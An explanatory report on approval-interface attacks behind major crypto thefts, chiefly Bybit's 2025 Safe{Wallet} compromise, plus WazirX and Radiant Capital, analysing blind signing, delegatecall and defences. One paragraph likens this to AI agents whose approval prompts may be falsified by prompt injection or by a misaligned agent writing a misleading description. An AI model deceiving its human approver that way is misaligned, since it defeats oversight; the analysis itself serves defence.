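# What large cryptocurrency thefts reveal about approval interfaces under attack

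## How a cryptocurrency transaction is approved

A cryptocurrency is digital money that exists as entries in a shared public ledger, the blockchain. Many computers keep copies of the ledger, and usually no bank, company or government runs it. Holders move money by signing an instruction with a secret number, and the network carries out any instruction with a valid signature. In several of the largest cryptocurrency thefts, the thieves got the rightful signers, or systems that sign automatically, to approve an instruction that did not do what it appeared to do. They did this without forging a signature or stealing a secret number. The exchange Bybit lost about $1.4 billion in February 2025 after a wallet interface showed its staff the wrong transaction.

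The approver is the person or system that must consent to an action. The approval interface is everything that shows the approver a proposed action and records the decision. Attackers now target both. The US standards agency NIST (2026) reports that they increasingly go after the people and systems that prepare and approve transactions, and try to trick legitimate signers into authorising malicious transactions.

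### Keys, signatures and the ledger

A private key is a secret number. Software derives a public key from it, and from the public key an address, which works like an account number. Nobody can practically work backwards from the public key to the private one. To authorise a payment, the holder's software combines the private key with the payment instruction to produce a signature, which anyone can check against the public key. A valid signature proves that someone with access to the private key signed exactly this data, but not what that person thought the data meant.

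Whoever controls the private key controls the money. *Ethereum accounts*, a developer guide for Ethereum, the blockchain on which many of the large thefts took place, states, "You never really hold cryptocurrency, you hold private keys". In *Blockchain Technology Overview*, an introduction published by NIST, Yaga, Mell and colleagues (2018) wrote that news of a cryptocurrency theft "almost certainly means some private keys were found". That was a reasonable inference at the time, and it explains why so much of the industry's security effort went into hiding keys, but it does not cover thefts in which no key is stolen.

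The software signs a hash of the instruction. A hash function turns an input of any size into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits on Ethereum, and changing a single bit of the input produces a completely different string. Two different inputs could in principle share a hash. For SHA-256, a common function with the same output length, Yaga and colleagues calculate that finding such a pair by trial would take about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts, or some 36 trillion years at the speed of the entire Bitcoin network in 2015. Two screens that show the same transaction hash therefore refer to the same data, but a person can't learn what the data will do by comparing the hashes.

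Once the network has confirmed a transfer, reversing it is usually impractical, and no bank can cancel it. A validator, one of the computers that maintain the ledger, places the transaction in a block, which becomes "finalized" over the following minutes. After that, according to Ethereum's guide *Transactions*, only an attack on the network costing many billions of dollars could change the transaction. Investigators can sometimes freeze stolen coins when they reach an exchange that a company controls, as Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* describes, but this doesn't reverse the original transfer. For most wallets, then, signing is the owner's last chance to stop a payment.

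### Wallets

A wallet is the program or device that keeps private keys and uses them to sign transactions; the money stays on the ledger. The SEC's *Crypto Asset Custody Basics for Retail Investors*, a bulletin from staff of the US securities regulator, distinguishes hot wallets, which are connected to the internet, from cold wallets, which are not. Exchanges commonly pay withdrawals from a hot wallet, hold most of their reserves in a cold one, and move money to the hot wallet when it runs low.

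A hardware wallet is a separate device that holds a signing key and has its own small screen. A computer sends it the exact data to be signed, called the payload. The device displays some information about the payload, and the owner presses a button to approve. Malware on the computer cannot simply copy the key, because it stays on the device, but the malware can still choose which payload the computer sends. *Storing Crypto Assets*, guidance from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, also warns that hardware wallets break, go missing and are sometimes breached by sophisticated hacking. For large holders, an attacker's choice of payload has mattered more than these weaknesses. NIST notes that advanced attackers can get past even cold-wallet controls if they compromise the wallet's surroundings or manipulate the steps that people carry out.

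Large holders rarely rely on a single key. They use a multi-signature wallet, or multisig, which executes a transaction only when a set number of its authorised signers have signed. In a 3-of-5 multisig, three of the five signers must sign, so the owners can lose any two keys and still reach their money, and a thief who steals two keys can't spend anything.

On Ethereum, a multisig is usually a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that runs when a transaction triggers it. A contract has no private key, so its code has to check the owners' signatures. In Safe, a widely used multisig, the contract stores the list of owners and the threshold, which is the number of approvals a transaction needs. Changing either one requires a transaction that the current owners approve. Owners therefore follow the same procedure to replace the owners as to pay a supplier, and a signer who cannot tell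 the two payloads apart may approve a change of owners while intending to approve a payment.

### One transfer from a 3-of-5 multisig

Suppose an exchange keeps its reserves in a 3-of-5 Safe wallet and wants to move 500 ether, Ethereum's currency, to its hot wallet. One of the five owners opens the wallet's web page, enters the recipient and the amount, and proposes the transfer. Software behind the page builds the payload. Leaving aside several fields that deal with fees, it looks like this:

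| Field | What it holds | In this transfer |
|---|---|---|
| To | The address that receives money, or whose code will run | The hot wallet |
| Value | An amount of ether, in units of a billionth of a billionth | 500 followed by 18 zeros |
| Data | Encoded instructions for a contract | Empty |
| Operation | Call or delegatecall | Call |
| Nonce | A running number that prevents a second execution | The next number in sequence |

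A plain payment leaves the data field empty, but anything more elaborate depends on it. The first four bytes usually select a function in the receiving contract, and the rest supplies the inputs. The data is written in hexadecimal, a notation that mixes digits with the letters a to f. According to *Transactions*, this makes it extremely difficult to verify what a transaction will do.

The operation field is a single digit, 0 for a call or 1 for a delegatecall. In a call, the wallet sends a request to another contract, which runs its own code on its own stored data. In a delegatecall, the wallet runs the other contract's code on the wallet's stored data. Any changes the code makes therefore apply to the wallet, as Behnke explains in a guide for the security firm Halborn. The code can also access the wallet's balance, according to course material from Blockchain Academy Mittweida.

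Delegatecall lets a wallet use Safe's more advanced workflows while keeping the core contract small. It also makes upgrades possible. Nobody can edit a contract's code after deployment, so developers often split a wallet into one contract that holds the money and stored data and another that holds the program. The first contract stores the second one's address and runs the code at that address through delegatecall. A delegatecall to hostile code can overwrite the stored address, after which the wallet runs the attacker's program.

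Once the payload is built, the browser shows the proposer a description of the transaction, giving the amount of ether and the destination address. The proposer signs, and a server passes the proposal to the other owners, whose browsers show it as awaiting their approval. Each owner then connects a hardware wallet, which shows its own version of the request. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) traces the proposal's route from the proposer's browser to the other owners in detail.

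How much that second version helps depends on the device and the format of the message. In *EIP 712*, Bloemen, Logvinov and Evans described the messages that wallets once displayed for signing as "an opaque hex string displayed to the user with little context". Their proposal, now a standard, keeps each field's name and type with its contents so that a wallet can list them. It also includes an application-specific value, which stops a signature meant for one application from working in another. A device that supports EIP-712 can show the recipient, value, data and operation as separate labelled lines, but a device without the necessary information may show only the words "Data Present", as the manufacturer Ledger acknowledges.

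EIP-712 labels the fields but does not translate their contents. Rivas and colleagues point out that if the data field holds an instruction to another contract, the signer still sees hexadecimal, because the wallet cannot detect that those bytes contain a further operation to decode. This problem affects many routine business transactions, though not the 500-ether payment, whose data field is empty.

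Signing a payload whose meaning the signer cannot read, or has not checked, is blind signing. The screen need not be lying for this to happen. In Ledger's account, a device in blind-signing mode presents the exact raw data, which is faithful to what the owner will sign and very hard for a human to read. (Clear signing is the remedy under development: the device shows the payload's decoded meaning before the owner signs.)

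When three owners have signed, software joins their signatures into a single value, and someone submits it to the network with the payload. The contract accepts a submission from any address, including one that doesn't belong to an owner, because the signatures alone authorize the transaction. It recomputes the hash from the submitted fields, confirms that each signer is a current owner, validates each signature, and checks that there are enough signatures to meet the threshold. The network executes the payload only if every check passes.

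These checks are strict, but they don't cover the description that the owners read in their browsers, because it is never sent to the blockchain. If all three owners relied on the same false description, the contract still receives three valid signatures.

### Description and payload

Call the description *D* and the payload *P*. With a private key *k* and a hash function *H*, the signature is

σ = Sign(*k*, *H*(*P*)).

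The formula does not include *D*. The approver judges *D*, but the signature authorises *P* and is mathematically bound to *P* alone. Approval protects the owner only if *D* is true of *P*, contains enough information to judge *P*, is understood by the approver, and is still valid when the network executes *P*. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

Whether *D* is true depends on the software that produces it. An approver using a browser page and a hardware wallet sees two displays, and Ledger advises users to compare them and cancel if they differ. This is sound advice, but it requires a device screen that the owner can read, and the comparison fails if both displays get their information from the same corrupted source.

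An accurate description of a transaction can still omit important information. It may show the correct recipient and amount but leave out the operation field, which determines whether outside code can rewrite the wallet. Some approvals also create standing authority, meaning power to act later without a new approval. For example, the owners of a Safe wallet can enable a "module", a separate contract that can then execute transactions without owner signatures. A description of that approval is complete only if it conveys how much the module will be able to do afterwards.

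Even people who use wallets regularly may not understand what they are signing. For *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, Qin and Duan (2026) surveyed 50 people, most of them experienced users. When looking at a signature request, 78% checked the amount and 71% the recipient's address, neither of which reveals a delegatecall. Few examined more technical fields. Most (64%) mainly trusted familiar interfaces or brands, while 32% relied on contract data that they could verify. In a follow-up, 30 people looked at simulated signing screens, and 43.3% said they would sign a request involving a suspicious contract, the same share as for an ordinary spending approval. They rated the two about equally risky. These are small samples of individual users looking at mock-ups, and the signers at an exchange may well be more careful.

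A sound approval can also become outdated before the transaction is executed. A signature does not expire unless the contract's code sets an expiry date, and anyone may submit a fully signed payload, so the approver does not necessarily choose when it runs. By then, the data stored in the contract it calls may have changed, or the reason for the transfer may no longer apply. The nonce prevents a payload from running more than once, but not from running after the facts that justified it have changed.

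A similar arrangement exists for AI agents, programs in which an AI model carries out tasks by running commands, sending messages or making payments. Before certain actions, the software pauses and asks a person to allow or refuse. The person is the approver, the text on the screen is *D*, and the exact command is *P*. The agent often writes part of *D*, so a false description can have two different origins. One is prompt injection, in which an outsider redirects the agent by hiding instructions in material it reads, such as a web page or an email. The other is a misaligned agent, one that pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, which can happen without any outsider.

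## Bybit, 2025: a wallet interface that showed the wrong transaction

On 21 February 2025, three executives of the Dubai cryptocurrency exchange Bybit approved a transfer out of one of the company's Ethereum cold wallets. Their browsers showed a false description of the transaction, and the payload they signed gave thieves control of the wallet. Ben Zhou, the chief executive, signed at home in Singapore. Thirty minutes later the chief financial officer phoned him to say the ether was gone, according to *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a New York Times report syndicated in the Oman Observer. The FBI blamed hackers backed by the North Korean government.

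The transfer was meant to be a routine top-up of Bybit's hot wallet from its cold wallet, which took place every two or three weeks. Zhou said in a livestream after the theft, summarised by the Spanish-language news site CriptoNoticias, that this top-up was to move about 13,000 ETH. The thieves took 401,347 ETH, about 31 times as much and about three-quarters of Bybit's ether, according to the research firm Four Pillars. They also took about 113,000 tokens that represent staked ether, which owners have locked up to help run the network. CertiK, a blockchain security firm, puts the total loss at about $1.46 billion. The thieves could take more than the planned amount because the payload replaced the program that controls the wallet.

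### How the attackers reached the wallet page

Bybit kept this money in a Safe multisig, and its signers used Safe{Wallet}, the web page that Safe runs. The attackers started with a Safe developer, who downloaded a software project onto a Mac on 4 February, probably because someone had tricked them into it. Safe and the investigation firm Mandiant published this finding in March, and *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (The Hacker News, 2025) quotes it. The project posed as a stock-investment simulator and contained malware.

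The developer was one of very few people with high-level access to Safe's Amazon cloud account. According to heise online's *Billion-dollar coup*, the account required a second login step every 12 hours. The attackers got round it by stealing session tokens, the temporary credentials that a cloud service issues after a successful login. The tokens worked only while the developer was logged in, so the attackers kept to the developer's working hours. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* reports that this also helped them stay undetected.

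The attackers could now change the files that Amazon's servers sent to every visitor's browser, and they altered part of the JavaScript code that runs the page. Investigators disagree about the date. Mandiant put the change on 17 February, while Verichains, a security firm that Bybit had hired, put it on 19 February at 15:29:25 UTC, as Richardson (2025) reported in The Daily Hodl. Even if the later date is right, the altered file was online for almost 47 hours before the theft. On 18 February, the attackers also put the two contracts they would need onto the blockchain.

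The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) reports that Sygnia, the other firm Bybit hired, found that the altered code acted only on transactions from two addresses. One was Bybit's wallet, and Sygnia thought the other probably belonged to the attackers, who may have used it to rehearse. Safe secured more than seven million accounts at the time, and anyone who tested the page with an ordinary account during those two days would have seen a correct description and signed a matching payload.

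Bybit's transaction triggered the malicious code on 21 February at 14:13:35 UTC, according to Coinspeaker's *Safe{Wallet} Under Fire*. About two minutes later, the attackers uploaded clean copies of the files. CertiK reports that they drained the wallet at 14:16:11, so they seem to have replaced the files before taking the money.

### Browser, payload and device

Zhou said that all the signers saw the correct destination address in their browsers, on a genuine Safe web page. An analysis of the altered script by Rivas and colleagues at the security firm NCC Group supports his account. When a signer pressed the button to sign, the script kept a copy of the intended transaction and sent a different one to the signing device. Once it had the signature, it put the original transaction back and attached the signature to it.

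Rivas and colleagues infer that Safe's server then stored the intended transfer with a signature that did not match it, and passed both to the next signer. If the server had stored the substituted transaction, the next signer's page would have displayed that one. The inference fits a later change to Safe's software, which now rejects such mismatches. But the attackers controlled the page's code, so they could have falsified the display in other ways.

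The table compares the two transactions. The middle column is a reconstruction from Zhou's account and from Bybit's usual transfers.

| Field | Transfer the signers intended | Payload they signed |
|---|---|---|
| To | A wallet belonging to Bybit | A contract written by the attackers |
| Value | About 13,000 ETH | 0 |
| Data | Empty | An instruction named "transfer", with an address and an amount of zero |
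| Operation | 0 (call) | 1 (delegatecall) |

On Ethereum, "transfer" is the standard name of the function that sends tokens from one holder to another, but a programmer can give the same name to a function that does something else. The attackers' version took the address that would normally identify the recipient and wrote it into the first storage slot, where a Safe wallet keeps the address of its controlling program. Because the operation was a delegatecall, the function overwrote that slot in Bybit's wallet rather than in the attackers' own contract.

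From then on, the wallet ran the attackers' program, which had functions for withdrawing its ether and tokens. CertiK thinks the attackers chose the name deliberately, since a function called "upgrade" might have made a signer suspicious. The attackers sent the signed payload to the network themselves.

Much less is known about the hardware wallets. Zhou used a Ledger device and said that its screen did not show the destination clearly. He saw a block of code, or "a lot of code" in Four Pillars' version, which could have been a hash (64 hexadecimal characters) or the contents of the data field. Candide, a company that sells a verification tool for Safe users, says that a Ledger shows only a raw hash for Safe transactions and that the owner must first enable blind signing. But Cyfrin, a blockchain security and training company, says that one model, the Ledger Flex, shows the full data structure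 in readable form along with the hashes. According to Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025), Bybit's signers probably saw labelled EIP-712 fields.

Rivas and colleagues leave open what the three devices displayed. They photographed the payload on a different make of device, a Trezor Model T, which lists the fields, and they note that a device without EIP-712 support would have required blind signing. The accounts of Zhou's livestream do not give the model or settings of his Ledger and describe only his own screen, so any answer for the three devices is an inference.

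### Three signatures and one source

Bybit's wallet needed signatures from three of six authorised signers, according to Cyfrin's *Unpacking the $1.4 Billion Bybit Hack*. This rule still protected against stolen keys, but did little to protect against a false description of the transaction. Sygnia found the altered script on every computer that Bybit had used to start or sign the transaction. Each browser substituted the same payload, so all three signatures covered it and the wallet's contract accepted them.

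Sharing one page made the signers easier to deceive. Let *p* be the probability that attackers falsify a signer's page, and *m* the probability that the signer then misses the fraud on the hardware wallet. One signer approves the theft with probability *pm*. Three signers with separate pages, which the attackers must falsify one by one, all approve it with probability (*pm*)<sup>3</sup>. If the three share one page, the probability is *pm*<sup>3</sup>, because the attackers only have to falsify that page once.

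If *p* is 1% and *m* is 90%, values chosen only for illustration, a lone signer approves the theft about once in 111 cases, three signers with a shared page about once in 137, and three with separate pages about once in 1.4 million. If nobody reads the device, *m* is 1 and three signers with a shared page are exactly as likely to approve the theft as one. The calculation also understates the risk of a shared page, because it treats the signers' mistakes as independent. Colleagues with the same devices and habits will tend to miss the same things.

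Earlier signatures can also reassure the people who sign later. Zhou signed last, and CriptoNoticias suggests that he may have trusted the multisig procedure to be safe, though he did not say so. His colleagues' signatures showed only that they had approved a transaction through the same interface. One signer's refusal would not necessarily have stopped the theft, because three of the other five could still have approved the payload. A signer who noticed something wrong would also have had to warn the others.

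The signers had separate keys and separate computers, and at least one of them, Zhou, was working from home. This separation would have helped against a burglar or a single infected laptop, but all the signers relied on the same file on a server that another company ran. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) traces the failure to the one page they all used. Four Pillars recommends that the signers of a multisig use different interfaces, and Check Point Research, the research arm of a security company, recommends validating each transaction through several independent channels. Bybit had the means to follow this advice, since alternative interfaces worked with the same wallets. Safe directed its customers to them on the day of the theft, while its main page was offline.

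### Whether the signers could have noticed

Changpeng Zhao, the former head of the rival exchange Binance, publicly asked how the attackers had got past the check on several signers' Ledger devices. He wondered whether the devices had shown something unreadable or the signers had not verified properly, and both may be true.

Reports of Zhou's admission differ slightly. CertiK understood him to say that he did not verify the transaction data on the Ledger. CriptoNoticias summarizes him as saying that he looked at the code, but "not completely in detail", and Cyfrin quotes him as saying that he "didn't check fully". Rivas and colleagues conclude that the signers signed blind, without careful checking, because they trusted the web page. Fierman, an analyst, gave Communications of the ACM the same explanation.

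Some specialists doubt that careful reading would have helped. Trail of Bits calls the technical differences "nearly impossible for most users to detect" in hexadecimal values without readable context. Rivas and colleagues also found that Bybit's signers had seen a similar transaction on 14 January, when the company moved mETH, a token that represents staked ether, using a delegatecall that looked like a token transfer. A signer who remembered it could have thought the operation type on 21 February was normal.

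GridPlus, which sells a competing hardware wallet, argues that the signers could not have detected the attack with the tools they were using. If their devices showed only a hash, they could compare it with the hash on the web page, but the attackers controlled that page and could have made it display the malicious payload's hash. The argument is sound for a device that shows only a hash. A signer with such a device would have had to calculate the correct hash from the intended recipient and amount, on a second computer that did not rely on Safe's page.

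On a device that listed the fields, the fraud was much easier to see than Trail of Bits suggests. Cyfrin names the unfamiliar recipient, the operation type and the strange address inside the data as warning signs. A signer who expected to send 13,000 ETH should also have found 13,000 followed by 18 zeros in the value field, but the value was 0. Signers could check the recipient and the amount without knowing anything about delegatecall. The January transaction does not explain these differences, because it moved tokens, for which a value of zero is normal, while this transfer was meant to move ether.

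The signers also had time for a proper check. Trail of Bits describes one that uses two computers and the hardware wallet and takes several minutes per transaction, but rejects it as unrealistic for ordinary users. Bybit, however, made this kind of transfer only once every two or three weeks, from a wallet that held more than a billion dollars, so the check would have taken three executives very little time relative to the money at risk. Trail of Bits counts the lack of a check on a separate device among the immediate causes of the theft.

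Bybit could probably have caught the substitution, though perhaps not with the screens its signers had. Rivas and colleagues conclude that people who design signing procedures should assume blind signing will happen and plan for it. A procedure that depends on busy executives reading hexadecimal every time, for years, will eventually fail.

Most of the public judgments come from companies with a stake in the matter. Bybit (2025) stated that the attackers were able to "totally deceive signers", and Bybit's *The Billion-Dollar Heist and What It Means for Crypto Security* maintains that the company followed the industry's best practice at the time. Charles Guillemet is an executive at Ledger, which made Zhou's signing device and also sells a storage system to companies. In 2025 he called such an incident "completely unacceptable" and considered Safe better suited to hobbyists than to large exchanges.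 Zhou was more self-critical than his company. He told the New York Times that he should have paid more attention to this area, and heise online's *Biggest theft in history* quotes him as saying, "We should have switched to a better system and moved away from Safe."

### From infected laptops to an altered file

The first explanation was wrong about where the attack had happened. On the day of the theft, Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) reported that the attackers appeared to have compromised several signers' devices. CertiK also thought this likely. Both had in mind an attack four months earlier on Radiant Capital, a lending service, in which attackers infected developers' computers and falsified what the developers saw in Safe's interface.

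Safe's team likewise wrote that day that it remained "confident there's no exploit in the official Safe {Wallet} frontend", according to Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe’s transaction security*. A spokesperson added that an attacker with such an exploit would not have chosen Bybit, since Safe had far larger customers. The spokesperson was assuming that attackers would go for the largest balance. But Bybit's regular transfers gave them a predictable opportunity, and an executive at another security company told The Block that they had probably waited for a profitable transaction of this kind.

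In its first statements, Bybit reported that the web address was genuine and that it had found no malware. Khan (2025), in *(Not So) Safe{Wallet}*, thought this suggested that the attackers had tampered with the software before it reached Bybit. If the address was genuine and the computers were clean, the problem was most likely in the page itself.

Forensic evidence followed on 26 February. Sygnia found the altered script in the Chrome cache on the signers' computers, which confirmed the tampering, as Sikder (2025) describes in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*. A public web archive had also captured the altered page on 19 February. These copies mattered because the attackers had restored clean files within minutes of the theft, so anyone who inspected the live page that evening would have found nothing wrong. That may be why Safe was so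 confident, although Safe has not given that as the reason.

Sygnia traced the root cause to "malicious code originating from Safe Wallet's infrastructure", as quoted in DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*. At that point, it had found no compromise of Bybit's own systems. Verichains reached the same conclusion. Safe then confirmed that the attack came through a developer's machine.

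The Safe Ecosystem Foundation's new statement (2025) was still easy to misread. It emphasised that outside researchers had found no vulnerability in the smart contracts or in the source code of the web page and services. Zhao complained of vague language. The statement was accurate as far as it went, because the attackers had changed the finished file on the server, which customers' browsers run, and not the source code that programmers write and auditors read. An audit could therefore have found no faults in the source code even though the page that Bybit's signers used had been altered.

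Browsers can guard against part of this risk through pinning, which means refusing to run a script whose hash differs from an expected value. Rivas and colleagues believe pinning would have stopped the attack if the attackers could change only the script files. If the attackers could also change the page that lists the expected hashes, they could have replaced the hashes too.

### What Safe changed

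Safe took its web page offline after the theft and brought it back in stages, restoring every network within two weeks. It replaced all credentials and encryption keys, rebuilt the servers' software and gave its developers new computers. It also deleted every pending transaction from its databases, in case any contained a malicious payload. These measures removed the intruders but could not rule out another break-in.

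Other changes dealt with the false description more directly. Safe's server now checks that a proposed transaction matches its hash and signature, and Rivas and colleagues confirmed that it rejects a mismatched proposal. This blocks the method they inferred from the script. It does not protect signers against attackers who control the page's program, because they can make the page send the server a matching payload and signature while displaying something else.

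CoinGape reported that Safe also temporarily removed its built-in connection to Ledger devices, which Bybit's signers had used. Safe upgraded its automatic detection of malicious transactions and added a warning for any transaction that would replace a wallet's controlling program, which is what Bybit's signers had approved. But a warning on a web page has the same weakness as a description on one. Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication, points out that the warning is worthless once attackers control the interface.

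Safe introduced a separate tool, Safe Utils, for signers who want to check a hash themselves. It also planned a second version of the wallet page on IPFS, a storage network that identifies each file by its hash. Changing a file on IPFS changes its address, so an attacker cannot quietly replace a page that users reach by a known address. Customers were wary of the original page for some time. It had handled between 40% and 70% of all Safe transactions before the theft, but Four Pillars found that it handled only 3% of transaction volume in March. The drop was partly due to the days when the page was unavailable.

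In November 2025, Safe launched Safe Shield, a security programme covering all its software (Safe, 2025). A separate project, Safenet, moves some of the checking out of the interface. In its trial version, according to Bankless, six organisations, including Safe's own company Safe Labs, run computers that examine each proposed transaction and block unauthorised delegatecalls, regardless of what the signers' screens show.

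## WazirX, Radiant Capital and DMM Bitcoin: three thefts of 2024

The substitution used against Bybit had already worked at least twice. In July 2024 thieves took about $230 million from the Indian exchange WazirX, and in October about $50 million from Radiant Capital, a cryptocurrency lending service. In both thefts the signers' computers displayed a genuine transaction while their hardware wallets received a malicious one. The attackers collected signatures over several attempts, during which genuine transactions failed. The signers treated the failures as routine and tried again, whereas Bybit's executives saw no error message. DMM Bitcoin, a Japanese exchange, had lost about $308 million in May, probably through an altered withdrawal request, though the police have published far less about that case.

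### WazirX: five signers and a custodian

WazirX kept the stolen money in a Safe multisig with six keys, any four of which could authorise a transaction. Five people at WazirX held one key each. Liminal, a Singapore company that sells wallet software and custody services, held the sixth in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs automatically. According to Liminal's *Update on WazirX Incident*, WazirX created the wallet before becoming a Liminal customer and later asked Liminal to import it so that staff could run it from Liminal's interface. Inc42's *Forensic Probe Reveals WazirX’s Systems & Laptops Not Compromised* reports that three people at the exchange normally approved a transaction before Liminal gave final approval.

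As further precautions, WazirX's signers used separate hardware wallets in three locations and opened Liminal's page from bookmarks, which protects against fake websites. Liminal's interface also held a list of approved destination addresses.

The day after the theft, WazirX and Liminal agreed that the signers had approved something other than what they saw, but each blamed the other. WazirX pointed to a "discrepancy between the data displayed on Liminal's interface and the transaction's actual contents", as quoted in CoinDesk's *WazirX, Liminal Custody Blame Each Other*. Liminal replied that its systems were intact and that the malicious payload had come from three WazirX computers.

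Liminal also published a sequence of events for 18 July. In the table below, A, B and C are the three WazirX signers, and GALA and USDT are tokens they were trying to send.

| Attempt | What happened | What the attackers gained |
|---|---|---|
| A creates a GALA transfer | Liminal's server receives a signature for a different payload and rejects the request | A's signature on the hostile payload |
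| B creates a GALA transfer | The server rejects it for the same reason | B's signature |
| A starts a USDT transfer, with valid signatures from two signers, and C approves | Liminal adds its approval and sends the transaction, but the blockchain refuses it because C's signature does not match | C's signature |
| The attackers submit the hostile payload with the three signatures | Liminal adds its approval and the network executes the payload | Control of the wallet |

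For each new transfer, Liminal's server calculated the correct hash and sent it to the signer's browser. A's browser returned a different hash and a signature that matched it. The server rightly rejected this, but A's hardware wallet had already produced the signature, and the attackers could copy it before it reached Liminal.

A signature on a hostile payload remains usable after a server rejects the request, because the rejection only stops that server from passing the signature on. The key, the payload and the wallet's nonce do not change, so the wallet's contract will still accept the signature from anyone who submits it with enough others. The signature becomes unusable only when the wallet executes another transaction with the same nonce or the owners remove that signer.

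The attackers therefore needed every genuine transaction to fail. *A deep dive of the $230 Million WazirX Compromise*, an independent technical analysis, explains that one successful transfer would have advanced the nonce and forced them to start again. This nearly happened in the USDT attempt. The attackers already held signatures from A and B, so they let both sign the real transfer. If a WazirX colleague with a clean computer had signed in C's place, the transfer would have succeeded and the two stolen signatures would have been useless.

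### Why Liminal approved the theft

Liminal says its key adds the final approval once the customer's side has supplied the required number of valid signatures. Under that rule, Liminal's approval depended on the same three people the attackers had deceived, so in practice the 4-of-6 wallet worked like a 3-of-5 wallet.

A Safe contract counts an owner who submits a transaction as having approved it, so the attackers did not need Liminal's module to sign the hostile payload as the employees had. According to *A deep dive of the $230 Million WazirX Compromise*, the module only had to submit the transaction, and an attacker using an employee's logged-in session could probably have made it do so.

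Liminal had two checks that could have made its approval more independent. The first compared the hash Liminal had calculated with the hash the signer returned. It caught the substitutions by A and B, but C's mismatched signature still reached the blockchain. According to the independent analysis, Liminal probably ran the comparison when a user created a transaction but not when a colleague added a signature to an existing one.

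The other check, a list of approved addresses, also failed to stop the theft. Liminal says the attackers filled the fields used for policy checks with legitimate details. The independent analysis suggests that the list may have covered only ordinary transfers, leaving other contract instructions unchecked, or that the attackers may have used an employee's session to add their own address. The theft was the only one of the wallet's 1,719 successful transactions to use a delegatecall.

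Liminal's main evidence against WazirX is the mismatched signatures, which Liminal says prove that the signers' machines were compromised. But its own server had received mismatches from two different people before it approved the theft. If a mismatch proves compromise, Liminal had that proof in time to suspend the wallet. Some steps took only seconds, so a human analyst might have reacted too late, but software could have withheld the final approval automatically.

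A refusal would have slowed the attackers but might not have stopped them. The contract accepted approval from any four of its six owners, so the attackers could have tried to deceive a fourth WazirX signer. They would have had to compromise another person's computer or wait for another signing session, and staff would have had more failed transactions to notice.

After the Bybit theft, Safe changed its server to reject any proposal whose signature does not match its contents. Liminal's server already did this for new transactions at the time of the WazirX theft in July 2024, but the attackers collected the rejected signatures anyway. The check is much more useful if a mismatch also freezes the wallet's other approvals until someone has found the cause.

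### Radiant Capital: three of eleven signers

Radiant ran lending pools on several blockchains. Any three of its eleven authorised signers could approve important changes to the pools' contracts. On 11 September 2024, a Radiant developer received a Telegram message from someone posing as a former contractor, who asked for comments on a report. The message linked to a ZIP file containing a PDF and Mac malware, according to The Record. By 16 October, the attackers controlled at least three developers' devices.

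Halborn, a security firm, criticises combining a low threshold with a large group of signers, because the attackers had eleven people to try and needed to succeed with only three. If each attempt to infect a signer's computer has an independent one-in-five chance of success, attackers reach three or more signers about 38% of the time in a group of eleven, but only about 6% of the time in a group of five. The advantage of a large group is that it protects the owners against losing keys.

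Radiant's signers checked more than Bybit's did. They used a service called Tenderly to simulate each transaction's effects, and several developers reviewed it at each signature stage. In its post-mortem, quoted in *Software Supply Chain Attack* (dshr, 2025), Radiant called the compromise "completely undetectable during the manual review" of Safe's page and the simulation. That is plausible, because the developers reviewed and simulated the genuine transaction, while the malware sent a different one to the hardware wallets.

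The hardware wallets were the remaining place to catch the fraud, and Halborn attributes the failure there to blind signing. Radiant maintains that it also verified payload data, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Radiant Capital Shares Update After Sophisticated Cyberattack Leading to $50M in Losses*. But if the developers copied that data from a web page on an infected computer, they may have verified the wrong payload. Radiant later advised signers to take the raw data from the wallet when it prompts for a signature and decode it in a separate tool. Developers have since written verification programs for this purpose.

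The three signatures gave the attackers control of the contract that managed Radiant's lending pools. They replaced the pools' programs with hostile versions, which kept the permission to move tokens that users had granted earlier during normal use of the service. The attackers could therefore empty users' wallets without asking them to sign anything new. The attackers had prepared contracts on four blockchains and carried out the theft on two, taking about $53 million by Halborn's estimate.

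SecurityWeek reported that Mandiant, which Radiant hired to investigate, attributed the theft to a North Korean group known as AppleJeus or Citrine Sleet. According to a ThreatCluster timeline, Radiant announced in June 2026 that it would shut down because it could not recover from the theft.

### Errors that people are used to retrying

The only visible sign of trouble at Radiant was that transactions failed and developers had to resubmit them. The post-mortem lists a dozen or so ordinary reasons for this, including changing network fees, congestion, synchronisation problems and signature errors. Radiant wrote that resubmitting was "a common and expected occurrence", so the developers saw no reason for suspicion. The attackers used the repeated attempts to collect one signature after another.

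A single retry under these conditions is reasonable. Let π be the probability, before anything goes wrong, that an attack of this kind is under way, and *f* the probability that an ordinary attempt fails for innocent reasons. If an attack always causes a failure and innocent failures are independent, the probability of an attack after *m* failures in a row is

π / (π + (1 − π)*f<sup>m</sup>*).

If π is 1 in 10,000 and *f* is 5%, values chosen only for illustration, the probability of an attack is 0.2% after one failure and 44% after three. A signer who sees only their own failure therefore has little reason to worry, even when all three failures together would be good reason to stop. Innocent failures often share a cause, such as a congested network, so three in a row are weaker evidence of an attack than the formula implies. That possibility is a reason to find out the cause before trying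 again.

The wording of the error also matters. Suppose an innocent fault produces a signature for the wrong payload only once in a thousand attempts. The same formula then gives a 9% probability of an attack after one mismatch and 99% after two. Liminal's server had detected this kind of mismatch, but by Liminal's account A and B saw a message that the transaction's creation had failed. A message that the returned signature belonged to a different transaction would have been far more alarming, and they would have learned from it that a signature for an unknown payload now existed.

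*A deep dive of the $230 Million WazirX Compromise* recommends a mandatory 24-hour delay after any signing failure. The delay would prevent the next signature. At WazirX, a pause after A's failure would have kept B and C from signing that day, and Liminal could have withheld its own approval in the meantime. The drawback would have been a late transfer from a wallet that held hundreds of millions of dollars. A delay in the web page alone would not cancel a stolen signature, and attackers who already had enough signatures could ignore it.

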